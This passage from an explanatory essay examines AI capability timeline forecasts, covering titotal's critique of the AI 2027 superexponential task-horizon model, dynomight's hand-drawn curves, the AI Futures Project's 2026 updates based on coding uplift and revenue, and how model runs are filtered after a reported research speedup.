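titotal thought the recent speedup was probably a blip or a move to a faster exponential. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts that the speedup is weak evidence for a superexponential curve and relies on two conceptual arguments. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite task horizon, so growth must eventually become superexponential if such an AI is possible with finite effective compute. Long tasks also share skills such as planning and correcting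 mistakes, so progress on them may generalise better than progress on short tasks, which depend more on specialised knowledge.

The infinite-horizon argument is weaker if AI systems keep making occasional random errors that they can't correct. On long enough tasks, the success rate would then fall below any fixed target, and the task horizon would stay finite. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the acceleration will become noticeable. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial between task horizons of weeks and months, which made the chosen curve too aggressive at shorter horizons.

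Another criticism is that the starting level does not affect the date when the task horizon becomes infinite. For d below 1, this happens after t₁/(1 − d) months, or 50 months if t₁ is 5 and d is 0.9. titotal objected that lowering the present task horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would not change the date.

The group replied that how easy a doubling is should depend on capability rather than the date. A forecaster who lowers the present task horizon should therefore also lengthen the present doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. In the group's example, the starting task horizon falls from 15 minutes to one millisecond. With d = 0.9, I calculate that this would delay the infinite horizon by about 29 years.

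This rule in effect treats a surprise in the level as lasting. If a new system arrives one doubling ahead and the lead is real, the whole curve moves earlier by the time that doubling would have taken. With a 5-month doubling time, that is 5 months for any value of d. If a forecaster using such a model changes only the starting level, the infinite-horizon date stays where it was, as it would if the forecaster expected the lead to fade. The forecaster therefore has to update the current doubling time as well.

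titotal also found an error in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had AI multiplying the speed of progress by 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting titotal's errors alone delayed the median by nine months. With fixes prompted by another critic and a few other improvements, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. That 27-month revision is over three times the standard deviation that lasting shocks contribute in the table for a threshold five years away.

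### dynomight's hand-drawn forecast

dynomight questioned whether the AI 2027 model needed its mathematics at all. Formal simulation is most useful when a system follows well-understood rules with complex results, as the climate does. But the AI 2027 task-horizon model essentially forecasts how fast one variable will rise, and it contains little firm knowledge about the path. dynomight instead drew 50 plausible curves by hand and counted when they reached task horizons at an 80% success rate.

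| Task horizon | Curves reaching it by 2050 | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 2032.3 | 2028.7 to 2039.3 |
| 1 year | 88% | 2034.8 | 2029.5 to 2041.4 |
| 10 years | 54% | 2037.7 | 2029.2 to 2045.0 |

The percentiles must leave out curves that don't reach the threshold by 2050, because only 54% of the curves reach a ten-year task horizon by then, yet the 90th percentile for that threshold is 2045. Leaving them out also explains why the 10th percentile is earlier for ten years than for the easier one-year threshold. Counting all 50 curves, the median for ten years is slightly after 2045, not 2037.7.

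Hand-drawn curves can include a stall, a jump or a lasting change of pace without a formula. But people can easily draw too few surprises, much as experts gave ranges for energy costs that were too narrow. In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project defends modelling in general by arguing that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. The December model also partly addresses dynomight's complaint, because it has separate inputs for compute, human labour and AI's help with research.

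### The 2026 updates

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, lowered the threshold, and changed other inputs. For a threshold 12 doublings away, the shorter doubling time alone would bring an exponential forecast forward by 18 months.

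*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The next table shows the effect of changing only the present uplift.

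| Present uplift | Doublings still needed | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 |

Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for uplift is 1.04, and the average from an Anthropic staff survey is 4. Either could be the current value, so measurement uncertainty alone could move the forecast date by two and a half years. Lasting shocks as large as those estimated for task horizons would shift the date with a standard deviation of only about five months.

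Anthropic's surveys implied that uplift minus one had doubled about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. The calculation used the date when the trend would have reached that capability, not the actual release date. This keeps a one-off lead from raising the estimated growth rate, which is sensible whether or not the lead lasts.

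The overall forecast is a weighted mixture of forecasts based on task horizons, uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave similar dates. But each method only estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then forecasts when that compute will be available. A lasting shock to compute or research progress would therefore move all three dates together. Brendan Halstead thought the combined model was overconfident, and lowered its 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

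These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore exclude a government-imposed slowdown, which could be a large and lasting negative shock.

### Filtering the runs after a surprise

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening.

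In the existing model's runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speedup in May gave later dates, because this implied slower growth than most of the selected runs had. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

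If the runs contain no shocks along the path, only those with unusual parameters can pass this filter. The surviving runs then keep those parameters permanently, just as every surviving run in the earlier example kept growing by 3 doublings a year. With lasting shocks in the model, a run could also match the November figure through a recent jump followed by more ordinary growth. A model with measurement noise would give some weight to runs with a smaller speedup, since METR's range was wide.

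AI tools that already help with research will remain available, which is a good reason to expect some of the speedup to persist. But the result had a probability of less than 4% under the model, which could also mean that the model's structure is wrong. If so, selecting its most extreme runs won't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the parameters and the structure, and reached no firm conclusion.
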